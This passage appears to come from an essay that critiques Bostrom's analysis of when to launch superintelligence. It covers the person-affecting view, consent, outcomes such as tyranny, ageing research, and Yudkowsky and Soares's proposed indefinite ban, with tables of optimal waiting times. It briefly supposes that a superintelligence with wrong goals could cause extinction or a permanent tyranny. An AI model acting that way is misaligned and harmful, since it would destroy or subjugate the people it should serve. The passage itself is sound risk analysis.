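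Another commenter objects to the person-affecting view by applying it to earlier generations. People in 1800 would have had the same reason to risk humanity's future for a chance at very long lives. On Bostrom's figures, the gamble would have been justified only if the chance of success was at least about 3%. A 5% chance would therefore have been enough, even though taking it would probably have prevented everyone alive today from being born. Most people would probably say that such a gamble was wrong, which is a strong reason not to let the person-affecting view settle the question alone.

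### Preferences and consent

The models measure people's gains and losses in years of good life. Häggström objects that most people also want other things, including for humanity to continue. He expects that an average person would say the prospect of living to 1,000 is worth less than a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe.

Bostrom accepts that people have such preferences. He thinks concern for children and grandchildren favours a later launch, while concern for parents and grandparents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel. This does not answer Häggström's point about people not yet born, because concern for them does not favour an earlier launch as concern for parents and grandparents does. Bostrom says a wish for the world not to end belongs in the analysis he set aside.

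Häggström also asks who has agreed to the operation. He thinks requiring consent from every person on Earth would be too much, since it would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority. A commenter on LessWrong similarly objected that a surgeon normally asks the patient. Bostrom replied that analysing the benefits and risks of surgery can help a patient decide, whoever has the right to make the decision. He also does not expect the actual decision to come from an ideally legitimate process, so he thinks it is useful to know which way to push it.

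That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not answer the demand for consent. An argument based entirely on the interests of living people is awkward to make if most of them, properly informed, would refuse. Bostrom observes that stated preferences can rest on mistakes about the risk or about how good life could become. A vote would mean more after public discussion of both. Even then, a younger majority could vote for a delay that many older people would not survive, so consent would not remove the conflict between age groups.

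### Other outcomes and other cures

The basic model allows only two results of a launch: everyone dies, or everyone gets a long life. An existential catastrophe could also leave people alive under a permanent tyranny, which some of them might consider worse than death. Even a small chance of this could greatly lower the acceptable risk. However, Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so the probability that it has the wrong goals could be higher than the probability of extinction. Benefits might also reach only some people, but this would change the highest acceptable risk only slightly, because the model uses average life expectancy. If half the population got the 1,400 years and the other half got only their usual 40, it would fall from 97% to about 94%.

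A more practical objection is that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence. The paper's main results assume that the death rate stays at 2.5% a year until the launch. If ordinary medicine cut it to 0.5% a year, then with a starting risk of 50%, the timing formula would give a wait of about 25 years and a launch risk of about 4%, instead of nine and a half years and 19%.

Bostrom considers this case and says people might reasonably wait 50 years if they became confident that age-related decline was about to slow by 90%, because most of them would expect to be alive at the end. He finds such a breakthrough more plausible if advanced AI is still several decades away. But he gives no probability for it, so the main tables leave out one of the best reasons to wait. The objection also suggests that research on ageing would be useful, because it could save lives directly and reduce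 how much living people would lose by accepting a careful launch.

### The case for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a much longer delay than any of the pauses above. As Bostrom describes their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they propose a treaty with no end date that would ban advanced AI, the computing facilities needed for it and research into better AI algorithms worldwide. They think superintelligence would almost certainly cause extinction if anyone built it in present conditions, but they seem to favour building it eventually. In the meantime, they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses who could help humanity build it safely.

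Much of their disagreement with Bostrom comes from their estimate of the launch risk. The table shows the best wait when the starting risk is 99%. The second and third columns give Bostrom's results for living people, and the last column uses the survival rule with a background hazard of 0.1% a year.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | People alive now, no discounting | People alive now, 3% discounting | Humanity's survival |
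|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 years | 18 years | 46 years |
| 1% | 36 years | 97 years | 239 years |
| 0.1% | 58 years | 825 years | 683 years |

If safety research is very slow and people discount their own future, even the person-affecting view supports a delay longer than anyone alive today would live, which for them is effectively a permanent ban. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, both views favour building superintelligence within this century. The choice between a ban and a shorter pause therefore depends on whose lives should count and on how quickly research could make superintelligence safe if it would otherwise almost certainly end in disaster.

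Bostrom worries that a worldwide ban would become permanent. A strictly enforced treaty would leave no country where development could continue, and the enforcement system might lead to global tyranny. If enforcement were weak, the work could move to secret projects or uncooperative governments. Even if nobody decided to give up superintelligence for ever, each group of healthy leaders might find a reason to wait a little longer. He also lists dangers shared by smaller pauses, such as a hardware overhang, an exemption for military projects, or a pause so early that it discredits later ones.

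The danger that a ban becomes permanent matters more when the launch risk is lower. The following figures assume that the goal is humanity's survival, that safety progress is 10% a year, that the background hazard is 0.1%, and that a ban either ends at the best time or never ends. If the launch risk is now 10%, launching immediately is better than a ban that has more than about a 7% chance of never ending. That threshold rises to about 47% at a launch risk of 50%, and to about 99% at a launch risk of 99%. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore accept nearly all of Bostrom's worries about a permanent ban and still prefer a ban to a launch, while someone who puts the risk at 10% would prefer a ban only under a treaty that governments could reliably end.
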